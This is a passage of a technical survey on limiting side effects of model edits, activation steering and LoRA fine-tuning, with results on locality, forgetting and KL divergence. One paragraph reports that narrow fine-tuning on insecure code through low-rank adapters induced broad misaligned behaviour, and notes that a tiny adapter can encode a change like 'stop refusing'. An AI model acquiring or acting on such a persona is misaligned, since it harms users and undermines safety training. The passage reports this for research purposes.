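Locality can also fall while the efficacy score stays high. When Fang and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B with facts from ZsRE, AlphaEdit still had a reliability of 0.97 after 1,000 edits, but its locality had fallen from 0.88 after 100 edits to 0.74. Locality then fell to 0.65 after 2,000 edits and 0.03 after 5,000. UltraEdit, which continually rescales its updates using running statistics, declined more steadily, with locality of 0.69 after 100 edits, 0.54 after 1,000 and 0.42 after 10,000. The decline also depends on the model. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model adapted for Southeast Asian languages, AlphaEdit's locality was still 0.95 after 1,000 edits.

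Fang and colleagues blame AlphaEdit's projection, which is computed from a finite sample of activations and can't cover directions that later edits add. This may explain the slow erosion, but it is a less convincing explanation for the sudden collapse. Norm anchoring doesn't change that projection, yet it delayed AlphaEdit's collapse on CounterFact from 4,000 edits to more than 21,000, so runaway norms are the more likely cause of the collapse.

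An alternative, HoReN, leaves the original weights frozen and checks each input against a memory of stored edits. It shifts the input's activation slightly toward the stored keys it most resembles, then compares only their directions. If the best match is too weak, the base model runs unchanged. After 50,000 ZsRE edits, all three scores were still above 0.89. The memory grows by about 4 million parameters per 1,000 edits, and locality depends on how accurately HoReN matches inputs to edits.

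### Steering only the inputs that need it

Selective steering relies on the same kind of recognition. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026), a small classifier at each steered layer gives every token a number h between 0 and 1, and the software replaces the activation with

(1 − h) · original + h · steered.

A token's activation barely changes if the token looks harmless, and gets nearly the full push if it looks toxic. The classifiers were trained on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless control sentences, and another 32 harmless sentences helped define the steering.

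In one example, the researchers used bananas as a stand-in for toxic content and steered a model away from them. They gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With ordinary steering at a strength of 1, the story broke off into computer code. With the gate, it remained a story about an old man and his children even at a strength of 2.

The main experiment compared toxicity under a common limit on capability damage. Perplexity on Wikipedia could rise by at most 5%, and MMLU accuracy could fall by at most a relative 3%.

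| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Contrastive activation addition on every token | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| The same with the gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |

The last three methods are alternative ways to adapt the push. CAST decides whether to steer, MERA scales the push by the distance from a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a push under a null-space constraint. Adding the gate cut the remaining toxicity by a further 23% to 37% compared with steering every token. But selectivity alone does not guarantee an improvement, since on Gemma, CAST left three times as much toxicity as ordinary steering within the same damage limit.

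### Steering only the prompt

A simpler restriction is to steer only a few prompt tokens and leave generation unmodified. The steering still affects the output because later tokens attend to the stored representations of the prompt. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li et al., 2026) adds a vector to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The vector's coefficient is learned together with its direction, which removes the need to search for a coefficient for each concept.

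On the AxBench tests, which give a single score from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, steering four tokens did slightly better than steering every token. With the simpler of two training objectives, the four-token version scored 0.76 against 0.74 on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 1.05 against 0.92 on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The difference in harm to other abilities was much larger. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems while each method steered the model toward an unrelated concept.

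| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Vector on every token | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |

Weaker steering probably accounts for some of the four-token version's accuracy advantage on the Gemma models. The mathematics prompts were around 1,000 tokens long, and the combined steering score on the smaller model was 0.36 when steering four tokens, compared with 0.66 when steering every token. On Qwen, the four-token version had the higher steering score, at 1.04 against 0.75, so weaker steering can't explain its better accuracy there. Steering every token was more robust when the prompt told the model to avoid the concept.

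Prompt-only steering applies only at certain positions in the text, but it still affects every prompt. That may be why Qwen's mathematics score fell by 19 points. A gate that detected mathematics problems could have left them unsteered.

### Spending a budget of tokens

Another option is to steer only a fixed share of tokens. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) chose the tokens at random. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Inducing fear or sadness required steering more tokens, and steering about 70% of them gave at least 75% of the full effect. Perplexity and repetition rose with the share of steered tokens.

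Steering half the tokens also halves the average steering strength per token. The original coefficient may have been larger than necessary to reduce toxicity, in which case steering every token more weakly might have worked as well. The best coefficient rose as the share of steered tokens fell, so strength and frequency can partly substitute for each other.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, give stronger evidence that the choice of tokens matters. They held the vector, coefficient and share of steered tokens fixed and changed only which tokens got the push. One rule, CFP, picks the tokens whose activations are least aligned with the wanted behavior. The other, CLABS, also keeps a running average of how far the response has fallen short, and steers each token with probability

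p₀ + a · (current shortfall) + b · (average recent shortfall),

cut off at 0 and 1. With invented settings of p₀ = 0.3, a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, a token with a shortfall of 1 gets the push half the time if the recent average is 0, and 80% of the time if the average is 1. CLABS therefore spends more of its budget on a lasting drift than on a brief dip.

With the smallest budgets, both rules changed behavior two to three times as much as random selection did. On the emotion tasks, CLABS kept 89% to 92% of the full effect while steering about half the tokens. As the next table shows, toxicity steering on every token raised the perplexity of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's responses to ordinary instructions from 23.0 to 41.2.

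| Share of tokens steered | Random | CFP | CLABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6 | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 27.8 | 26.5 |

Perplexity on a model's own output can be misleading, but repetition followed the same pattern. A judge model preferred CLABS's responses at the 50% setting to unsteered ones in 56% of comparisons, compared with 50% for random selection and 43% for steering every token. The coefficient was the same throughout, so it can't account for these differences alone. CFP did nearly as well as CLABS on fluency and slightly better with the judge, so memory seems to matter less than choosing tokens by their need for steering.

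### Protection depends on the sample

The main objection to locality constraints is that they protect only the sample used to define them. Xu and colleagues describe the ideal edit as one that changes the model's behavior on every input within its scope and on none outside it. But nobody can list all the inputs outside the scope, so an editing method relies on a sample of keys, and a steering gate on a few dozen control sentences.

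The evidence supports the objection most clearly for inputs close to the edit, and damage from unlearning is similarly concentrated near its target. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit had a locality of 0.74 on ZsRE but 0.19 on WikiBigEdit, where the test questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts. HoReN, which never changes the original weights, had 0.99 on ZsRE and 0.65 on WikiBigEdit. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as prompt complexity, so closeness may not explain the whole gap. But norm anchoring showed a similar contrast on Llama 3 8B, where locality fell by 29 points on CounterFact's neighboring facts and stayed level on ZsRE.

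But the objection is too strong if taken literally. The joint-equivalent edits didn't target MMLU questions, yet accuracy on them fell by only 2 points over 9,000 further edits. A gate needed only 32 control sentences to keep damage small on Wikipedia text and MMLU. A modest sample can protect many inputs unlike those in it, presumably because ordinary inputs share many directions in activation space.

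How well steering gates handle harder cases is still largely unknown. A toxicity classifier can easily distinguish encyclopedia articles and exam questions from insults. A news report that quotes a threat, or a victim's account of abuse, would better test whether the gate separates toxic writing from writing about toxicity.

Adding such near misses to the protected sample is sensible, but protecting them exactly can make the edit affect other keys much more. Suppose the editor in the two-number example has to make the full change at (1, 1) while leaving (1, 0.9) exactly as it was. The only solution multiplies the first number by −9 and the second by 10. The ordinary key (3, 0), which used to get 30% of the wanted change, now gets 2,700% of it in the opposite direction.

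## LoRA rank limits the capacity of the update

A locality constraint needs a sample of inputs to protect. A limit on LoRA rank needs none, because it restricts the shape of the weight change itself. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, the adapter, for each matrix. The adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA,

where r is the rank, A has r rows, B has r columns and α is a scaling factor. Each row of A responds to one direction in the incoming activation, and the adapter then adds the matching column of B to the output. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

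With so few directions, the adapter has little room to interfere. An activation at right angles to all 16 rows of A gets exactly the output it had before, and such activations fill 4,080 of the 4,096 input dimensions. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Take Only What You Need*, turn the intuition into a bound on forgetting:

rise in the old loss ≤ G·‖ΔW‖ + (L/2)·‖ΔW‖².

G is the steepness of the old loss before the update, L is the limit on how fast its slope can change, and ‖ΔW‖ is the update's Frobenius norm. That norm is at most √r times the product of the spectral norms of B and A. If the spectral norms stay the same, cutting the rank from 64 to 4 divides the ceiling on the first term by 4 and the ceiling on the second by 16. Lu and colleagues report that the spectral norms stay nearly constant across ranks when training includes weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. But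 rank affects the bound only through the size of the update, so the bound can still be large for a rank-1 update if B and A are large.

The CoDyRA experiments used LoRA to train CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognize aircraft. At higher ranks, the model learned more but also forgot more. The best compromise was a moderately small rank that varied with the matrix and the task. The CoDyRA method therefore starts with several directions per matrix and penalizes each one it keeps, so that training drops those the task doesn't need.

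### What rank, α and the learning rate control

Rank sets how many directions the update can span and how many parameters are trained, α scales the whole update, and the learning rate sets how far A and B move at each step. Because these three interact, comparing ranks is tricky.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains why the formula divides by r. BA is a sum of r one-direction updates, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. With α fixed at 32, training starts the same way at every rank. Many other projects set α to 2r, which keeps the multiplier α/r at 2. At the same learning rate, the first updates then grow in proportion to the rank, so a rank-256 adapter starts out moving 16 times as fast as a rank-16 one. Differences between ranks under this rule therefore partly reflect differences in update strength.

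α and the learning rate also duplicate each other to some extent. Under Adam, the usual optimizer, doubling α has no effect on training if the experimenter also halves A's starting values and its learning rate. Across 14 models, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. An experimenter who used one learning rate for both would make LoRA look gentler than it is in normal use.

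### Learning less and forgetting less

LoRA's reputation for forgetting less goes back to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on code or mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text or smaller sets of questions and answers. They measured learning with HumanEval for code and GSM8K, a set of school math problems, for mathematics. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science. The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 256, except for one LoRA figure at rank 64.

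| Training data | New skill, LoRA | New skill, full | General tests, LoRA | General tests, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 22.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.9% (rank 64) | 41.4% |
| Math, raw text | 20.3% | 29.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Math, questions and answers | 63.4% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

The skill scores are the best that each method reached, while the general scores come mostly from late in training, so the scores in a row don't come from a single pair of models. Even so, LoRA clearly kept far more of the model's general ability than full fine-tuning did when trained on code. On mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, and with raw text it also learned much less. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA could offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning the better one for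 mathematics.

Models trained at higher ranks learned more but generally also forgot more. After four passes through the code questions, models trained at ranks 16, 64 and 256 scored 35.8%, 41.7% and 49.8%. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters, which may be why models trained at low ranks scored lower.

A model that learns less should also forget less, whatever the training method. This seems to partly explain the result in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trained BERT, an older language model, on several tasks in sequence. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA's final accuracy was lower (59.5% against 64.5%) even though it forgot less, so it must have learned the tasks less well to begin with.

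In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) removed this confound by training RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to equal accuracy with both methods. LoRA still did less damage to the model's predictions on its original training text. But this advantage depended on the settings, and at a high learning rate LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, LoRA lost the earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks did worst. This is the opposite of the BERT result. The models and tasks differed, and Shuttleworth and colleagues retrained the classification layer before each test, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Whatever the reason, a low rank doesn't guarantee low forgetting over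 a series of updates.

### Small adapters can make large changes

Thinking Machines Lab tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tuned the learning rate separately for each. When trained on written examples, high-rank LoRA adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of math problems. On a larger and harder set, a Qwen model followed almost the same learning curve with adapters of different ranks as with full fine-tuning. With both methods, it developed the same habits, such as backtracking and checking its work.

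The explanation compares the amount of information in the training data with the amount the adapter can store. Each response in this kind of reinforcement learning gets a single reward, which carries roughly one bit of information, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 responses each provides about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the Llama model has 3 million parameters, and earlier work suggests that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits. Written examples contain more information, around one bit per token. Memorizing 100 million tokens would therefore take about 100 million bits, or a rank of about 17, though useful learning shouldn't require memorizing everything.

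This arithmetic is only a rough guide. Biderman and colleagues trained on code questions totaling 73 million tokens. A rank-16 adapter on Llama 2 has about 40 million parameters, which should be enough to store them, yet it scored far below full fine-tuning. Training evidently doesn't always use an adapter's capacity efficiently.

The bit count is also a reason not to rely on low rank for safety. If a rank-1 adapter can hold everything a model learns from 320,000 rewards, it can also hold a change such as "stop refusing", which takes very little information to specify. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports training a Qwen 2.5 model to write insecure code through adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. Misalignment on unrelated questions was worst at rank 1 and close to zero at rank 64. Among coherent prose answers, it fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1%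 at rank 64.

The suggested reason is that a small adapter can most easily fit the examples by strengthening a harmful persona the model already has, while a larger one has enough capacity to learn the narrow skill separately. Measurements of the persona's direction in activation space fit this explanation but don't establish it, and the pattern also depended on model size.

There is some evidence that limiting the rank helps keep reinforcement learning stable. *Structure Over Scale* reports that with GRPO and moderate batch sizes, raising the rank past a threshold made performance collapse beyond recovery. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse, so the threshold may depend on the training setup.

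### Few directions can still be strong

Rank is the number of directions in an update and does not limit their strength. A rank-1 update with a singular value of 10 and a rank-100 update with 100 singular values of 1 both have a Frobenius norm of 10, but their spectral norms are 10 and 1.

Suppose activations of length 1 were equally likely to point in any direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. The average squared change in the output would be 100/4,096, or about 0.024, for both updates. So at a fixed Frobenius norm, a lower rank concentrates the disturbance on fewer inputs without reducing its average. Real activations favor some directions over others, so the damage depends on how strongly activations on ordinary text point along the direction that the update amplifies.

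### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues found signs of this concentration in trained models. They compared the strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the original matrix. Nearly every strong vector had a close match in the original after full fine-tuning, but some had none after LoRA. They called these unmatched vectors intruder dimensions.

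An intruder is a new mixture of many of the original singular vectors, and the fine-tuned matrix amplifies that mixture strongly. It can be nearly orthogonal to each original singular vector even though those vectors together span the whole space. For example, a vector spread evenly over 4,096 of them has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97 in RoBERTa models trained at different learning rates and 0.59 in Llama 2 models. To test for causation, the researchers weakened only the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 Llama model trained on mathematics, reducing that intruder to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit didn't come from shrinking the matrix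 in general.

This is good evidence that intruders cause some forgetting, though they can't be the only cause. Two-thirds of the forgetting remained in that example, and full fine-tuning often causes more forgetting than LoRA even though it produces almost no intruders.

*VeFA* (2025) objects that the cosine test could find intruders in a model that behaves identically to the original, because reordering a network's hidden units can change the singular vectors of its matrices without changing any output. The objection is mathematically sound but probably matters little here, because fine-tuning makes small changes to existing weights, which shouldn't reorder the units. The weakening experiment also measured losses, which don't depend on how anyone labels the vectors.

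### A threshold for each layer

Intruders appear only when an update is strong enough. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate the required strength for each matrix. They multiply a trained adapter by a number s, where s = 1 is the adapter as trained, and predict that an intruder will appear at

s* = θ / ( (α/r) · σ₁(BA) ).

Here σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, and θ is the matrix's tolerance, which depends only on the original weights. For a square matrix and an update in a random direction,

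1/θ = the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over all of W's singular values σᵢ,

where z lies just above the largest of them.

Suppose W has 1,000 singular values, one equal to 2 and the rest equal to 1. Setting z 1% above the largest, at 2.02, gives a tolerance of 1.47. An adapter with α/r = 2 and σ₁(BA) = 0.5 has a strength of 1, so s* is 1.47. The adapter is below the threshold as trained, but doubling α would raise its strength to 2, which is above the threshold. An earlier rule of thumb, which uses W's largest singular value as the threshold, would wrongly give a tolerance of 2.

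Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 9,840 matrices from 18 adapters for seven models. They scaled each adapter through 25 strengths and recorded where the first intruder appeared. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of matrices. Thresholds within one adapter are similar, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Using each adapter's median measured threshold for all its matrices would have scored 83%, although nobody could know that median in advance. Moving z between 0.01% and 3% above the top changed the tolerance more than twofold in a typical matrix.

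The formula distinguished matrices with intruders from those without, at the strength actually used, with an average score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within an adapter, its rank correlation with the measured thresholds averaged 0.66, slightly below the older rule of thumb's 0.72. A refined version averages two ways of locating the top of the spectrum. It was chosen after the study's own adapters had been examined, but on six adapters trained by other people, its estimates were within a factor of two for 99.7% of matrices.

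To measure damage, Xie and Alanwar found the strength at which each of 16 adapters raised perplexity on Wikipedia text to 1.5 times its original value. This strength had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the adapter's median threshold and was typically 1.4 times that threshold. The comparison used measured thresholds rather than predicted ones. A larger adapter also needs less scaling to reach either point, so size alone could produce much of the correlation.

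### Equal-norm tests and a cap on strength

One experiment separated the effect of size from that of position relative to the threshold by scaling up only the layers past their thresholds, then only the layers below, with the same total Frobenius norm added each time. On a rank-256 adapter for Mistral 7B, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. On Qwen and Llama models, scaling the layers past their thresholds did only about 1.5 times as much damage as scaling those below. Scaling the layers past their thresholds was therefore more harmful in all three, but the very large gap comes from Mistral alone, which is a fragile model.

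Among artificial updates of equal norm, one with a single strong direction, chosen at random, produced intruders in every matrix at almost exactly the predicted strength. The same update never produced any when it was aligned with the matrix's own strongest directions. Spreading the update over 16 random directions tripled the strength needed to produce intruders. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over hundreds of directions, and its strongest new direction reached less than 1% of the threshold in a typical layer.

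The practical version of the law caps α in each layer so that the trained adapter should end at 70% of the threshold. On the Mistral adapter, the cap cut the rise in perplexity by 62%. HellaSwag, in the last column, is a common-sense test. The original model scored 62.6% on it.

| Mistral 7B, rank 256 | Rise in perplexity | School math | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 4.71 | 64.6% | 53.4% |
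| Caps based on the threshold | 1.77 | 66.0–68.4% | 57.8–58.5% |
| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 68.8% | 59.0% |

Halving the learning rate worked even better, and a uniform reduction in α did about as well as separate caps for each layer. The law is therefore useful for estimating how strong an update a model can take, but not for allocating the update between layers. That estimate can save training runs. On Qwen, which was already well below its thresholds, the cap changed almost nothing. The method needs one earlier run to set a calibration constant, and nobody has tested whether that constant carries over to other model families.

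The same experiments show that rank is an indirect control. On Mistral, with α set to 2r, raising the rank from 8 to 256 increased the share of matrices with intruders from 49% to 91%. Raising the learning rate by the same factor of 32, at rank 256, increased the share from 0% to 100%. On Qwen, with rank fixed at 64, switching to rsLoRA, which divides α by √r instead of r, increased the share from 1% to 66%.

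### Spreading the update over more directions

If concentrated updates cause the damage, an adapter should forget less when it spreads its update more evenly across its directions. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured evenness with the effective rank. They divided each singular value by the sum of the singular values, computed the entropy of the resulting shares, and exponentiated the entropy. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 2.2.

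A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained with LoRA on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa. Raising the rank from 4 to 512 lowered perplexity on the training mixture from 6.10 to 4.38, but raised it on Wikipedia text from 13.6 to 15.5. The rank-512 adapter had an effective rank of only 265. Adding a reward for evenness at rank 512 lowered Wikipedia perplexity by about 1 point and left learning almost unchanged. The benefit was larger at rank 896, the maximum for these matrices.

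| Rank-896 adapter | Effective rank | Training perplexity | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 361 | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| Small reward for evenness | 668 | 4.38 | 15.3 |
| Cap on the spectral norm | 583 | 4.40 | 15.7 |

At these settings, using more directions was associated with less forgetting, the opposite of what the simple argument for low rank predicts. But capping the spectral norm did almost as well without rewarding evenness, so the experiments can't show whether forgetting fell because the update was more spread out or because its strongest direction was weaker.

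They also pose a problem for the intruder account. Forgetting fell sharply with the reward, but the share of singular-value weight on directions without a close original counterpart barely changed, from 96% for standard LoRA to 97%. The conflict may come partly from different definitions. Sawada and Goyal counted every direction in the matrix and required a cosine of at least 0.9 for a match. This put nearly all the weight in one category, so their measure couldn't detect much of a difference. Xie and Alanwar counted only the ten strongest directions and called a vector an intruder when its best cosine was below 0.5.

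A more direct approach is to cap the adapter's singular values. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (Wi and Park, 2026) sets the cap at a chosen percentile of the original matrix's singular values, so it adjusts to each layer. Wi and Park found that in ordinary LoRA training of RoBERTa, the adapter's singular values grew as accuracy on the original training task fell, and that their method reduced this drop in accuracy. Their theorem is weaker support for the cap, because its bound uses the Frobenius norm, which depends on all the singular values and not only the largest. Weight norms are also poor predictors of forgetting across different training methods.

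### Whether rank matters when tasks are far apart

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, argues that forgetting depends mainly on the angle between two tasks' gradient subspaces, the sets of directions in which training on each task pushes the weights. Forgetting should be nearly the same at any rank when the angle is large, but rank should matter when the subspaces overlap, which would explain why Biderman and colleagues saw more forgetting at higher ranks.

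In artificial tasks with controlled angles, forgetting did vary by less than 1% across ranks 1 to 32. Real tasks gave weaker support.

| Rank | Ten image tasks | Five language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| 8 | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| 16 | 12.7% | 10.8% |

On the image tasks, forgetting rose by more than half between ranks 4 and 8. With only three ranks and three to five runs at each, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect of rank. Steele also kept α at 16, so the multiplier α/r fell from 4 to 1 as the rank rose. Biderman et al. and Xie and Alanwar used α = 2r, which kept the multiplier at 2. Some of the apparent disagreement about rank may come from this difference in scaling.

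The fitted law also implies more forgetting when the subspaces are farther apart, which is odd because the usual argument for separation is that it protects the old task. Steele suggests that more diverse tasks may be easier to forget in these experiments. If so, the angle is partly a proxy for task diversity.

*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni et al., 2026) reaches a different conclusion about angles, using a two-layer network simple enough to solve mathematically. When the network hadn't fully specialized in its first task, forgetting was low for nearly unrelated tasks and peaked at intermediate similarity, where the second task reused old features but distorted them. At that similarity, raising the rank above five, the number of features underlying the task, increased forgetting without helping the network learn the second task. Once the network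 had fully specialized, LoRA caused as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

The rank-invariance claim and the threshold law can both be partly right, because they concern different kinds of forgetting. Steele measured accuracy on particular earlier tasks, which may lie far from the new one. Xie and Alanwar measured perplexity on general text, which draws on so many of the model's abilities that few updates can be far from all of them. A developer who wants to preserve general ability therefore can't rely on distance between tasks to make a strong update safe.

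A low rank does not steer the update away from the channels the model already uses. In an 18-layer image classifier, Marchetta and colleagues found that the share of the LoRA update that fell on the channels most important to the first task stayed at chance level at every rank. Freezing those channels reduced forgetting for the same amount of learning on the new task.

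## Which measurement best predicts forgetting

Limiting an intervention is useful only if the limited quantity tracks the damage. For training, the strongest candidate is forward KL on the new task's prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues compared it with about ten other measurements and concluded that it predicts forgetting best, regardless of the training method. Other researchers have since found a weaker relationship in language models, and a reversed one in a few settings.

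### Reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues began by comparing supervised fine-tuning on correct examples from another source with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or calls to software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can.

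Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task while scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed almost level. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but caused much more forgetting, especially when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with sharp losses on other tasks. Using a larger model didn't prevent this. Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost a lot of their other abilities when supervised fine-tuning brought them to high accuracy in chemistry.

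The researchers then looked for one quantity that would put the runs of both methods on a single curve. This required hundreds of fully trained models, so they switched to a network small enough to train that many times.

### The digit experiment

The small network has three layers. Given an image of a handwritten digit, it must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Like an open-ended writing task, this has many equally good solutions. The network first learned this task together with a second one, recognizing items of clothing, from 500 images of each. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

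Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the right parity, while the supervised runs used arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Across around 500 trained networks and checkpoints per method, the supervised runs again forgot more than reinforcement learning at the same accuracy. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digit task, all the methods fell on the same curve.

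The table shows how well a quadratic curve in each measurement fits the amount of forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L2 is the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the vector of changes.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
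| Weight change, L2, weighted by each weight's importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in output probabilities, L2 | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

Two other popular candidates, the rank of the weight changes and the number of weights changed, failed as predictors. Every method made full-rank changes, so rank couldn't be used to distinguish them. Rounding in a low-precision number format made reinforcement learning seem to change fewer weights, but the difference disappeared at higher precision.

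Shenfeld and colleagues also varied KL deliberately, because a good fit doesn't show that KL affects forgetting. Suppose any even digit is a correct answer for an image of a 6, and the network gives each even digit a probability of 16% and the odd digits 20% in total. The closest distribution that is always correct gives each even digit 20%, at a reverse KL of 0.22 nats. Answering 0 every time is just as correct, but its reverse KL is 1.83 nats. The researchers calculated the closest distribution for every image and drew "oracle" labels from it. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

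This is stronger evidence than the R² values, but the oracle test was easy. In the network's original training, the labels were random digits of the right parity. The oracle labels are almost the same, so it isn't surprising that further training on them did little harm. Labels like these don't exist for a task that requires new behavior.

The table also describes only this small network. In the language-model experiments, the forward-KL curve had an R² of 0.71, and the researchers attribute the unexplained variance to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. A gap of 0.03 between forward and reverse KL in a digit classifier is a weak reason to prefer one over the other for a language model.

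The table also doesn't rule out every internal measurement. In a separate test on language models, the researchers checked whether Wikipedia paragraphs that the base model represented as similar were still similar after training. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, where 1 means no change. This measure compares paragraphs with one another, so it isn't affected by a shift that moves all their representations together, whereas the same shift would produce a large plain activation distance.

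### Why on-policy training stays close

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy with much less KL.

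Their explanation starts with the simplest on-policy method, which samples answers, throws away the wrong ones and trains on the rest. The answers that remain keep their original relative odds. For any distribution q that is always correct,

KL(q‖base) = KL(q‖base restricted to correct answers) − ln p,

where p is the probability that the base model answers correctly. The choice of q affects only the first term, which is zero when q keeps the original odds. Filtering therefore picks out the closest perfect solution, at a cost of −ln p. The penalized objective in reinforcement learning approaches the same solution as β shrinks toward zero.

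Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated filtering and fitting converges to the closest perfect solution to the starting model, among those the model can represent. They call this preference RL's Razor. The proof assumes a reward of 0 or 1 and an exponential family of models, to which neural networks generally don't belong. It also concerns reverse KL, although forward KL predicted forgetting better. Real algorithms follow the theorem only loosely, since Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that GRPO fell well short of the best reward possible for its KL.

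Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about on-policy data by removing parts of GRPO. Dropping its KL penalty had little effect on how much models learned or forgot, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, learned less but also forgot little. Supervised fine-tuning could cause far more forgetting than GRPO. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on arithmetic puzzles, its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero with supervised fine-tuning but was 42.0% with GRPO.

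One of their results counts against the idea that a nearby target is enough to prevent forgetting. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on its own correct answers to MMLU questions, all sampled before training began. Those answers already followed the closest perfect solution, much like the oracle labels, yet the model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. Its KL was also about ten times as large, so the result fits the proposed law. It also shows that training can move a model well past a nearby target, probably because of the high learning rate and the small sample of five answers per prompt. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass over the data removed most of the forgetting.

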